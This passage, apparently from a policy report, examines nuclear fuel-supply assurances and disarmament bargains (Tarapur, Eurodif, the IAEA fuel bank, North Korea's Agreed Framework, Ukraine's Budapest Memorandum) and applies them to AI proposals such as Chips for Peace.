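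GAO warned that customers might turn to other suppliers, and that the United States would then lose the influence over their nuclear policies that it had as the dominant seller. No private American company had firmly committed to building the next plant. The warning mostly proved correct, though the shift had begun before the United States stopped taking orders. Two European ventures, Eurodif and Urenco, were already planning enrichment plants, and the Soviet Union was offering to enrich uranium for slightly less. In 1979 staff at the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote that Europeans were increasingly dissatisfied with American policies that seemed "erratic, disruptive and restrictive". A law article, *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), concludes that foreign competition was perhaps inevitable but that American policies hastened it.

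Brazil, which had received conditional contracts, reacted most strongly. In June 1975 it signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight reactors and for enrichment and reprocessing technology. Its military government had other reasons to want that technology, so the American decision may have helped justify the agreement more than it motivated it.

### Tarapur and the 1978 Act

India already had a firm contract when its fuel supply failed. Tarapur, on the coast north of Bombay, has two light-water reactors that the American company General Electric built in the 1960s. France had also offered India reactors, without safeguards. Research published by the Wilson Center attributes India's choice of American reactors, which came with partial safeguards, to a favourable American loan. The loan was thus at least part of the reason India accepted inspections and dependence on foreign fuel.

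The two governments made their agreement on 8 August 1963, according to the text reprinted in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/154*. It came into force that October and was to last 30 years. The United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, and India agreed to fuel the station only with that uranium. A contract followed in May 1966, according to Singh's *Fact file of US nuclear policy in South Asia*. The exclusive arrangement helped the United States keep track of the material, but it also kept India from arranging a second supplier.

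The plutonium in India's 1974 explosion came from the CIRUS reactor. Tarapur remained under inspection, and the United States kept sending fuel for several years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 then required recipients of American fuel to accept safeguards at all their nuclear facilities, and gave existing customers about two years to comply.

India refused, and each government could plausibly accuse the other of breaking its word. India had accepted inspections at Tarapur, and it argued that one party could not add a condition halfway through a 30-year agreement. American supporters of the Act replied that India had changed the situation first, by using American heavy water to help make a nuclear explosive after promising peaceful use.

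The United States had promised to supply Tarapur with fuel for 30 years, but each shipment needed an export licence from the regulators. If they refused, the president could overrule them, and Congress could then overrule the president. In May 1980 the regulators unanimously refused licences for two shipments, and President Carter approved the shipments anyway. In September the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block them, but the Senate sided with Carter by 48 to 46.

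The Senate vote only briefly postponed the end of American supply. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the upper house of parliament about the "inability" of the United States to supply Tarapur under the 1963 agreement, and said that Washington had proposed France as a substitute in July 1982 (Rajya Sabha, 1982). The first French fuel arrived in May 1983.

The substitution kept the reactors running and spared both governments from declaring the agreement over. They still disagreed about Tarapur's spent fuel, which contained plutonium. India held that American restrictions on that plutonium would lapse when the agreement ended in 1993. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief for the American side, argued that India was already in breach and that the United States could suspend the French deliveries until India gave assurances. It urged the US government to act soon,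 because the deliveries would end in 1993.

India later bought fuel for Tarapur from China and Russia. Most of the reactors it built for itself use natural uranium, so they do not depend on foreign enrichment. In the talks that led to India's 2008 exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, Indian negotiators had Tarapur in mind and obtained American support for a fuel reserve that could last the lifetime of India's reactors. The United States also promised that, if supplies stopped, it would join India in asking other friendly suppliers to restore them. A reserve on Indian soil protects India better than another promise of deliveries would. It also weakens suppliers' threat to cut off fuel if India tests another weapon.

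### Eurodif

France founded Eurodif in 1973 with several other European countries to enrich uranium at a plant in southern France. The partners would help finance the plant and buy its product, but only France would have access to the technology. According to Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant*, Iran took over Sweden's 10 per cent share under an agreement of 27 June 1974. At the time, the United States had stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium, which left Iran with provisional American fuel contracts for two reactors and offers of conditional contracts for six more.

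Iran held its share of Eurodif indirectly. According to a report quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, the Franco-Iranian company Sofidif owned 25 per cent of Eurodif, and Iran owned 40 per cent of Sofidif, which gave Iran a 10 per cent stake. The Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* reports that the shah's government also lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion towards the plant in 1974 and paid another $180 million for future enrichment in 1977. MEES's *Financial and Banking News* dates the loan to 1975.

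After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the Eurodif agreement and stopped paying. The simplest account, that Iran paid and France kept the uranium, leaves out this decision. The order for two French power reactors ended in April 1979, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*, and two German ones stood unfinished, so Iran had no working power reactor that could have used the fuel.

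A long legal dispute followed. Iran wanted its loan back, and French companies wanted compensation for the cancelled orders. The law report *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021) covers the companies' attempt to seize the repayments that France owed Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986), citing Iran's news agency, put France's first partial repayment at $330 million. The two sides settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion in all, including interest.

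By then Iran wanted nuclear power again and asked for enriched uranium under the old contract. France refused to deliver, saying the contract had expired in 1990. According to an apparently official French statement reposted by the website Akhbarboom, the 1991 agreements gave Iran no right to take uranium from the plant. Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran.

France's position in the contract dispute looks fairly strong, since Iran had cancelled first and recovered its loan with interest. But the outcome is discouraging for anyone who hopes part-ownership can guarantee supply. The plant was in France and operated under French law, so Iran's 10 per cent share gave it no way to obtain uranium that France did not want to release.

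Iran has cited Eurodif as proof that it must make its own fuel. That experience may help explain why Iran was reluctant in the mid-2000s when Russia proposed that it give up enrichment at home and join a venture on Russian soil. But France's refusal cannot fully explain Iran's programme. Iran had begun secret work on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, several years earlier, in the mid-1980s.

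### The fuel banks

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Governments then looked for ways to make foreign fuel dependable enough that fewer states would want their own plants. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel reserve under IAEA control if governments added $100 million. The IAEA lists the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan among the donors. The donors expected the money to cover the reserve's costs until 2036.

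The IAEA's board authorised the bank in December 2010, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. The bank holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in north-eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA says this could power a large city for three years, which is roughly the output of one large reactor over that time. The agency owns the uranium, and the plant's operator looks after it.

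A country can ask for the uranium only as a last resort, under criteria that the board has already approved:

- Exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply to a nuclear power station, and the country cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, and it is complying with it.
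- The IAEA has found no diversion of its nuclear material, and the board has no safeguards problem in that country under consideration.

The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the board informed. The country pays the market price in advance. The board set the criteria beforehand, so its members do not vote on each request. This should protect a country in good standing from the kind of vote that nearly stopped the Tarapur shipments. But a majority on the board can still make a country ineligible by keeping a safeguards complaint open.

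The bank would not have helped in either of the two best-known failures. India had no comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the United States cut off its fuel because it refused to accept one. Iran had no working power station when France refused it uranium in 1991, and once it had a reactor, its safeguards record would have disqualified it for years. The bank is better suited to a customer whose supplier fails to deliver because of a war, an accident or a quarrel unrelated to nuclear weapons.

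The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan also has practical limits. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements* reports that the IAEA needed a transit agreement with Russia because Kazakhstan has no ocean port. The IAEA later arranged a route through China as well. One of the original deliveries took more than four weeks, according to Nuclear Engineering International, though a reactor operator could probably wait that long. But the bank holds uranium as a chemical compound, not as finished fuel, so a customer would still need a manufacturer to turn it into rods of the right design. If the only manufacturer had joined the boycott, the uranium would not solve the problem.

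Russia, the United States and Britain have set up assurances of their own.

| Assurance | What it provides | Who decides | In place since |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | About 90 tonnes, owned by the IAEA | IAEA director general | 2019 |
| Russian reserve, Angarsk | About 120 tonnes, owned by Russia until release | IAEA director general; Russia then delivers | 2010 |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | About 230 tonnes, owned by the United States | United States government | 2011 |
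| British Nuclear Fuel Assurance | No stock; a promise not to block exports of enrichment services | British government, once the IAEA confirms that the customer qualifies | 2011 |

The United States created its reserve by diluting highly enriched uranium it no longer wanted for weapons so that reactors could use it. This is the largest of the stocks, but it depends on the same government and export laws that led to the Tarapur cut-off. Britain's assurance addresses a narrower danger, that a government might revoke an export licence for political reasons while its companies are still willing to sell.

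The Russian reserve is at a centre in Siberia. Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine each took a 10 per cent share in the centre without access to its technology, much as Iran did in Eurodif. Russia later invaded Ukraine, which shows how badly relations with a host can deteriorate.

No country appears to have drawn on any of the four. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that the operator of the Kazakh plant has confirmed that nobody had asked for the IAEA bank's uranium since the bank opened. This is partly good news, because a last-resort supply should rarely be needed, but nobody has tested whether the uranium would ship on time in a real dispute. Customers have managed without the banks because several companies now compete to enrich uranium. That competition, which the American halt on orders encouraged, probably helps most customers more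 than the banks do.

Nuclear fuel is also easier to insure than AI services. Uranium in a reactor keeps producing electricity for a year or more after the last delivery, and a customer can keep a spare load in a warehouse. Hosted access to an AI model stops as soon as the owner blocks it, a risk demonstrated by the June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to Anthropic's models. Storing a copy of the model's weights as a backup would give the customer the model itself, whereas a customer that stores uranium doesn't learn how to enrich more.

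### The dispute over the right to enrich

Many developing countries distrusted the fuel banks because earlier offers had required states to give up enrichment and reprocessing. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers guarantee fuel to states that renounced both, and refuse enrichment equipment to any state without a working plant. In 2006 six supplier governments suggested assurances for states that chose not to pursue these technologies. Critics, citing Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, objected that this would have added a second division to the one already in the treaty, with some states allowed to enrich and the rest obliged to buy from them.

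Eight members of the IAEA's board, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, voted against the Russian reserve in November 2009. Some of them had enrichment technology or might want it, so they had commercial as well as legal reasons to object.

The reply was that recipients would not have to waive any rights. The IAEA states that the bank does not affect its members' right to develop their own fuel-cycle facilities, and the criteria for releasing fuel do not require a country to forgo enrichment. Russia's terms contain a similar assurance. These assurances seem to have calmed much of the opposition. In December 2010 no board member voted against the IAEA bank, though six abstained.

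The reply was legally sound, but the critics were right about the purpose. Some advocates did hope that the bank would dissuade countries from building enrichment plants, as The Express Tribune reported when Kazakhstan agreed to host it. Still, offering countries an alternative is much milder than demanding a promise not to build them, and a country that distrusts the offer can ignore it. Because no recipient had to give anything up, the banks offer little evidence on whether a supply guarantee can persuade a state to forgo a capability it wants, which is what an AI bargain would have to do.

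### The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Iran

The United Arab Emirates did renounce enrichment and reprocessing on its territory in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, a promise Americans call the "gold standard". It had no enrichment programme, so it mostly gave up the option of starting one, and Spaniel's model therefore implies that a modest reward should have been enough.

The reward was still substantial. The agreement allowed the transfer of American technology and parts for reactors that the Emirates bought from South Korea, and the four reactors at Barakah now produce about a quarter of the country's electricity. The Emirates also avoided relying on the United States for fuel. In 2012 its nuclear company divided about $3 billion of fuel contracts among six suppliers from several countries, so no single government could easily cut off its supply, even though the country had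 no enrichment plant of its own.

According to the Arms Control Association, the Emirates can also ask to renegotiate if another state in the region obtains more favourable terms from the United States. Such a clause makes it safer to sign first, but it also makes the supplier warier of later concessions, because it may have to extend them to the first signatory. Few countries have followed the Emirates. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts 26 American nuclear cooperation agreements in place, of which only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet the gold standard.

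Saudi Arabia insisted on keeping its full enrichment rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* by the American advocacy group J Street. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement that could allow enrichment. They will first study enrichment together for two years. If both then agree in writing, enrichment could begin at up to 5 per cent, and the limit could rise to 20 per cent after a further study.

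Press accounts describe a "black box" enrichment plant that Americans would build and operate on Saudi soil, keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. The Arms Control Association doubts that this separation would last. Saudi experts could learn a lot from the joint study and from the information that regulators and inspectors need, and the government could seize the plant if relations broke down. The United States has never before provided enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons, even in a black-box plant. If the study recommends against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could reportedly pursue its own after ten years.

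President Trump cast doubt on American promises to Saudi Arabia before the agreement had come into force. The day after announcing it, he wrote that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The text contains no such condition. The law firm Steptoe reports that he also said Saudi Arabia would have to forgo enrichment permanently, which contradicts the agreed terms. In early December, AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expected the agreement to take effect later that month, but said the Democratic majorities elected in November could still make it hard to carry out (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Saudi Arabia's supply, like India's in 1980, depends on both the American president and Congress.

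The agreement may undermine the Emirati bargain, and the Council on Foreign Relations asks whether the Emirates will now seek similarly relaxed terms. It could also complicate American demands on Iran. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump has suggested he wants Iran to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. Iran will be less willing to agree if its rival across the Gulf could have enrichment technology on its soil much sooner.

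Iran and the United States remained far apart in late 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April. In June, Iran and the United States set a deadline of 17 August to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the lifting of sanctions, but missed it, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). On 15 November, an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran would not suspend or reduce enrichment to obtain a deal, according to *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

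The other obstacle is the uranium Iran has already enriched. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has repeated that Iran will not send it abroad under any agreement (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 11 November). Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018 even though Iran was complying, so Iran has reason to keep its current stock as a fallback. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in an interview quoted by Iran's official news agency on 6 December that Iran did not trust the United States but was still willing to negotiate.

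## Paying states to give up a weapons programme: North Korea and Ukraine

In 1994 North Korea and Ukraine agreed to give up existing nuclear facilities or weapons in exchange for energy, money and promises about their security. Under both deals, each side delivered a little at a time and could stop if the other did. Ukraine handed over its last warhead in 1996. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years, then restarted it and tested a bomb.

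### The Agreed Framework

In the early 1990s North Korea had a working reactor at Yongbyon that could generate 5 megawatts of electricity, and a partly built reprocessing plant. It was also building reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts. All three designs used graphite where CIRUS had used heavy water, and like CIRUS they could make plutonium without imported fuel. In 1993, during a dispute with the IAEA over how much plutonium it had already made, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By spring 1994 the crisis threatened to become a war.

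The two governments settled it in Geneva that October. The IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994 Between the United States of America* (1994) gives the text of the deal. The White House summarised a later agreement on supplying the reactors in *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995). Together they laid down six steps:

1. Within a month, North Korea would freeze its graphite reactors and reprocessing plant, and IAEA inspectors would monitor the freeze.
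2. Within three months, the United States would arrange the first shipments of heavy fuel oil. These would rise to 500,000 tonnes a year and continue until the first new reactor was ready.
3. An American-led consortium would build two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each, with a target date of 2003.
4. When much of that work was complete, but before the key nuclear parts arrived, North Korea would let the IAEA establish how much plutonium it had made.
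5. As those parts arrived for the first reactor, North Korea would start sending its stored spent fuel abroad.
6. North Korea would begin dismantling the frozen facilities when the first new reactor was complete, and finish when the second was.

The two sides also agreed to lower trade barriers within three months and to open liaison offices in each other's capitals.

According to the Federation of American Scientists (1996), the oil compensated North Korea for the energy it would lose from all three graphite reactors, two of which were unfinished. Burning 500,000 tonnes of oil a year in power stations would supply roughly 200 megawatts continuously. That is close to what the three reactors might have produced together, and about 40 times the output of the one that worked. The size of the offer therefore reflected the programme North Korea was likely to have, as Spaniel's model would predict.

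The new reactors were much safer to give away than CIRUS. Plutonium from their spent fuel is less suitable for weapons, and operators must shut them down to refuel, which makes it easier for inspectors to notice a diversion. North Korea could not make the fuel. It also promised not to reprocess the spent fuel, and to let it leave the country if the consortium asked.

Critics still thought the offer too generous. An essay from the Hoover Institution objects that it rewarded a flagrant violation of the treaty. According to the essay, American negotiators saw war as the only alternative and thought North Korea might "mellow or fall apart" in the years it would take to build the reactors. If American officials did think that way, the long schedule made the promise easy to make, and North Korea had good reason to doubt it.

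### Who would pay for it

The United States did not want to pay for the reactors, estimated to cost $4.6 billion. It founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) with South Korea and Japan in March 1995, partly to share the cost. Aoki (2017), in *KEDO*, reports that South Korea offered 70 per cent of the cost of the reactors and Japan about $1 billion, while the United States took the lead in raising money for the oil. North Korea was to repay the cost of the reactors over 20 years without interest, though some KEDO members doubted that it ever would.

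In his *Letter of Assurances in Connection with the Agreed Framework* (1994), President Clinton personally pledged to North Korea that he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil, but he could not spend money without Congress. The Senate did not have to ratify the framework because it was an executive agreement, but the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* notes that Congress would still play a critical role in carrying it out. Less than three weeks after Clinton signed the letter, the Republican Party, which largely opposed the deal, won control of both houses.

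In January 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress that the annual cost to the United States would be $20 million to $30 million, which was far too low. Manyin (2005), in *U.S. Assistance to North Korea*, puts American aid since 1995 at more than $1 billion, about 40 per cent of it energy aid through KEDO. That is around $50 million for each year in which oil was delivered. The European Union added $15 million a year in return for a seat on KEDO's board, and Japan paid into an account meant to prevent delays, but the oil was still often late.

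The reactors fell much further behind. The supply agreement took 14 months to negotiate, although the framework's target was six. KEDO then had to build a port, roads and housing at Kumho, a rural site on the north-east coast, and clear four million cubic metres of rock and soil. Japanese officials held up work because an environmental report used the Korean name for the Sea of Japan. In 2001 North Korea withdrew its labourers to demand higher pay, and KEDO brought in workers from Uzbekistan at greater expense. KEDO poured the first concrete for a reactor in August 2002, although both reactors were due to be ready in 2003.

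Even a finished reactor might have supplied little electricity to North Korea, because the country's grid could not have carried its output and no KEDO member wanted to pay the billion dollars or more that a new grid would have cost. The companies making the components also wanted protection from claims after an accident. 38 North's *KEDO* (2021), written by a former member of KEDO's staff, argues that North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, saw the reactors above all as tangible evidence that the United States meant to change the relationship.

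### The collapse and the two accounts of it

According to the Wikipedia article *Agreed Framework*, North Korea started a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb, in the mid or late 1990s. The article quotes Joel Wit, who coordinated the framework at the State Department, as saying that the US government had known about the cheating since 1998. The Clinton administration carried on with the deal. In October 2002 the Bush administration confronted North Korea about enrichment, and the deal collapsed within three months.

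In November 2002 KEDO's board decided to stop oil shipments from December. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen facilities, according to *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of the month and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003. KEDO suspended construction in December 2003 but kept about 120 caretakers at Kumho, who put protective coverings over exposed steel. The last 80 workers left by ferry on 8 January 2006, according to Brookings (2006), with the two reactors still unfinished.

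KEDO officially blamed North Korea, saying it had long failed to take the steps the supply agreement required. The former staff member writing for 38 North says the Bush administration "pushed it off a cliff". He recalls that in September 2005 an American negotiator announced support for ending KEDO without warning its headquarters, while its workers were still in North Korea. He thinks nearly finished reactors would have given the United States real leverage, though he concedes nobody can know whether they would have stopped the weapons programme.

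There is strong evidence that North Korea broke the framework. The agreement did not list any enrichment plant among the facilities to freeze, but it required North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment, and to stay under IAEA safeguards. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. The United States had also fallen behind on its commitments, since the oil came late and the liaison offices never opened, but these failures were less serious than running a secret weapons programme.

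Stopping the oil was still probably a mistake. North Korea was receiving it in exchange for keeping its plutonium frozen, and that plutonium was available within months, whereas the enrichment programme was years from producing a bomb. KEDO's founding agreement allowed "appropriate steps" if North Korea broke the terms, so the board could have chosen a narrower response.

The freeze kept North Korea from making much more plutonium while it lasted. The small Yongbyon reactor produced about 25 megawatts of heat, so by the rule of thumb for CIRUS it could have made nearly six kilograms of plutonium a year, about enough for one bomb. The 50-megawatt reactor could have made roughly eight times as much. By 2002 it had decayed so badly that North Korea never finished it, which was the deal's most lasting achievement. But about 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed at Yongbyon during the freeze, containing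 enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. North Korea reprocessed them after the inspectors left, and carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

### What Ukraine had to sell

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined. It also had some 2,500 tactical warheads, meant for use on or near a battlefield. People often object to calling these weapons "Ukraine's arsenal" on the grounds that Ukraine never had operational control of them. *The Trilateral Process* (2011), by Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, reports that the Russian and Ukrainian governments both said launching a missile from Ukraine required orders from Russian headquarters as well as from the Ukrainian president. American officials thought Ukraine might be able to gain the power to launch alone,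 but it had not done so.

In autumn 1993 American officials learned to their surprise that Ukraine had physical custody of the warheads in storage, with only Ukrainian troops guarding them. The Russian military trusted its former colleagues to look after the weapons but had removed the firing devices as a precaution.

The objection is therefore right that Ukraine could not have fought a nuclear war in 1993, but Ukraine still had something to sell. Russia could not collect the warheads without Ukraine's consent, and the highly enriched uranium inside them was valuable regardless of who held the launch codes. Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament* reported that the uranium might earn Ukraine $1 billion.

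Keeping the weapons would also have been expensive. Soon after independence, Ukrainian officials met senior officers of the missile force to consider keeping them. The warheads had a service life of 10 to 15 years at most, and Ukraine had no test site and no supply of tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion and decays over time. Building a nuclear industry to maintain the warheads would have cost billions of dollars. The government never made this review public, perhaps because doing so would have reduced what Ukraine could ask for in return for giving them up.

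Ukraine had already learned that it was hard to get paid for warheads after handing them over. By May 1992 it had sent all its tactical warheads to Russia without any agreed payment. When it later asked to be paid for the uranium in them, Russia refused to supply fuel in return. Russia eventually agreed to cancel $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt, but insisted on keeping this out of the published agreement so that other former Soviet republics would not ask for the same. Ukraine probably got even that much because it still held the strategic warheads.

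### The Trilateral Statement

Russia and Ukraine tried to settle the matter at a summit in Crimea in September 1993, but the agreement collapsed almost at once. The United States then joined the talks, and the three presidents signed a statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. The National Security Archive's *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) says that in the first ten months Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia. Ukrainian observers would watch Russia dismantle them.

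Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of cash and had to make the fuel before it received anything in return. The United States advanced Russia $60 million that it would owe anyway under a separate contract to buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, so the advance cost it little. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling missiles and silos. The presidents used private letters to set a deadline of 1 June 1996 for removing the last warhead, because Ukraine's government did not want to tell parliament how fast the warheads would go. The National Security Archive's record of the Moscow meeting gives the period as 28½ months.

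In February 1994 Russian and Ukrainian officials agreed on monthly schedules for sending warheads to Russia and fuel to Ukraine. The first 60 warheads left in March, and Ukraine confirmed in April that fuel had begun to arrive. Shipments continued through disputes over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet and a change of president in Ukraine. The last two warhead trains left on 31 May 1996, one day before the deadline.

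The method worked because delivering in instalments limits how much a party can lose if the other cheats. Suppose a party gives up C in total by keeping its side of a deal. If it delivers everything first and the other party cheats, it loses C. If it delivers in n equal instalments and stops as soon as the other does, it loses only C/n. Ukraine sent about 1,900 warheads over 27 months, or about 70 a month, so if Russia had defaulted, Ukraine would have lost payment for less than 4 per cent of the total.

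The last instalment is the weak point, because no later delivery depends on it. Each party needs a reason outside the exchange to finish, but that reason only has to outweigh what it would gain by withholding one instalment. Ukraine wanted American aid and closer relations with the West. Russia wanted to sell its uranium to the United States, and the United States had told Russia that the sale depended on fair payment to Ukraine. Even so, a dispute over the debt relief threatened to stop the final shipments in May 1996, until the two governments settled it. Some proposals for AI agreements use this kind of phased exchange.

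### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine also wanted protection from Russia. It asked for a treaty with security guarantees, and the United States refused. James Baker, secretary of state under the first President Bush, had agreed to offer only promises that the United States had already made elsewhere, and neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted a treaty that would need the Senate's approval. American lawyers chose the word "assurances" because "guarantees" implied the kind of commitment the United States gives its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both, so the American delegation stated for the record that the weaker meaning applied.

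The leaders of Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the six-paragraph *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession to the Treaty* (United Nations, 1994) in Budapest on 5 December 1994, as Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In it, the other three countries promise to respect Ukraine's borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, and not to use nuclear weapons against it except in narrow circumstances. They also promise to ask the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if it faces aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". All four countries agree to consult if anyone questions whether a signatory is keeping these commitments.

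The Budapest Memorandum sets no penalty for breaking a promise and does not require anyone to defend Ukraine. Its only provision for outside help depends on the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Ukraine feared Russia more than any other state, so Russia's assurance mattered most, and it was also the most exposed to the commitment problem.

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, and Ukraine called for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum. On 4 March President Putin argued that if Ukraine had undergone a revolution, it was a new state with which Russia had no signed agreements. The next day, Ukraine's foreign minister met his American and British counterparts in Paris. Russia's foreign minister was in the city but did not join them. On 15 March Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations that October, almost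 20 years after signing it. Russia launched a full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022 and vetoed another resolution the next day. The United States and Britain have given Ukraine a great deal of military aid, but the memorandum did not oblige them to.

Ukraine had good reasons to give up the warheads. They were ageing and costly, and neither Washington nor Moscow was prepared to accept a nuclear Ukraine. Giving them up also made Ukraine one of the largest recipients of American aid by the late 1990s. The terms are easier to criticise than the decision itself, because Ukraine accepted a permanent risk in exchange for a promise it could not enforce once the last warheads had left.

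### What each side held at each stage

| Stage | What had changed hands | What the recipient still held |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, November 1994 | Nothing; the freeze had begun | All its reactors, the reprocessing plant and the spent fuel |
| North Korea, December 2002 | Eight years of oil shipments | The same, though the unfinished reactors had decayed |
| Ukraine, May 1992 | All tactical warheads, with no agreed payment | About 1,900 strategic warheads |
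| Ukraine, November 1994 | At least 200 strategic warheads due, against 100 tonnes of reactor fuel | Most of the strategic warheads |
| Ukraine, June 1996 | All warheads, against fuel, debt relief and aid | Empty missiles and silos, and the written assurances |

North Korea's first step was reversible, so it could take that step before it received anything. Being able to reverse it protected North Korea if the Americans defaulted, but also let it return to making plutonium within weeks. Ukraine could not undo its deliveries, since Russia took the warheads apart. It could accept this because its compensation was reactor fuel, which Russia could not take back once it was in a Ukrainian reactor.

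The exchange of oil for a freeze in North Korea resembled the Ukrainian exchange. The oil deliveries and the freeze could both continue month by month, and when one stopped the other soon followed. The reactors, which were the largest part of the payment, were much harder to divide because an unfinished reactor produces no electricity. After eight years North Korea had nothing usable from them, so it had little to lose by leaving the deal. Smaller conventional power stations, finished one at a time, would have given it something to lose much sooner, though North Korea had asked for reactors.

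## Chips for Peace and related proposals for AI

No government has yet agreed to forgo frontier AI in exchange for benefits from another, so the possible terms come from proposals, mostly by researchers. The fullest is *Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI. It starts from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech and draws loosely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and its democratic allies would be the core members because together they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the AI chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted three commitments.

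- *Safety regulation.* Each member would require frontier AI systems built or used on its territory to meet common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks. It would monitor large compute providers to find out who might be building such systems, and could treat less dangerous AI as it liked.
- *Benefit sharing.* The members that gain most from frontier AI would pay for programmes that spread the gains, especially to poorer members.
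- *Nonproliferation.* Members would try to keep non-members from building, buying or stealing high-risk systems. They would protect model weights from theft and control exports of chips, and later perhaps of cloud computing.

O'Keefe intends the three commitments to support one another. Members lose some business because of regulation and export controls, and the shared benefits compensate them. The export controls stop a laxer country from undercutting the members that regulate. They also make membership worth having, since a state outside the agreement would lose access to the best chips and data centres.

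Chips for Peace mostly proposes that states regulate frontier AI rather than abstain from it. A member could build the world's most capable system if that system met the standards. Only non-members would have to go without, and they would receive nothing in return. A typical laggard state would therefore give up little by joining, and by Spaniel's logic a modest benefit should be enough to attract it. The plan gives less guidance on what to offer a state that must close a serious programme.

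Recipients could choose among several forms of benefit: subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, domestic training and institutions, and cash. If the supplier changed its mind, a country would keep the money it had received and the people it had trained, but it could lose subsidised access immediately.

O'Keefe worries more that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep any chips and weights it had received, much as India kept the CIRUS reactor. He wants benefits that strengthen recipients without helping them defect, and thinks the whole plan may depend on finding tools that do this. His closest example is hardware on exported chips that would block certain uses, an idea he calls speculative.

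*Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a sympathetic response in JOLT Digest, asks what the United States would gain from sharing its best technology with countries that might give nothing back or even use it against the United States. It answers that China could otherwise make the offer first. The paper would invite states that could become technologically independent, even if they do not share American values. A promise from these states not to develop frontier AI independently would also be the most valuable.

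### How much the threat of exclusion is worth

Under Chips for Peace, a central organisation would write the standards and national governments would apply them. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, and a state that failed to comply could lose its membership and its supply of frontier hardware and software.

This penalty works against countries that import chips. If the United States stopped paying for the promised benefits, the penalty would affect it much less, because its companies design most of the chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could retaliate, since American chip companies depend on them. O'Keefe expects allies to want procedures that restrain "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". A country that only receives benefits would depend on these allies to take its side.

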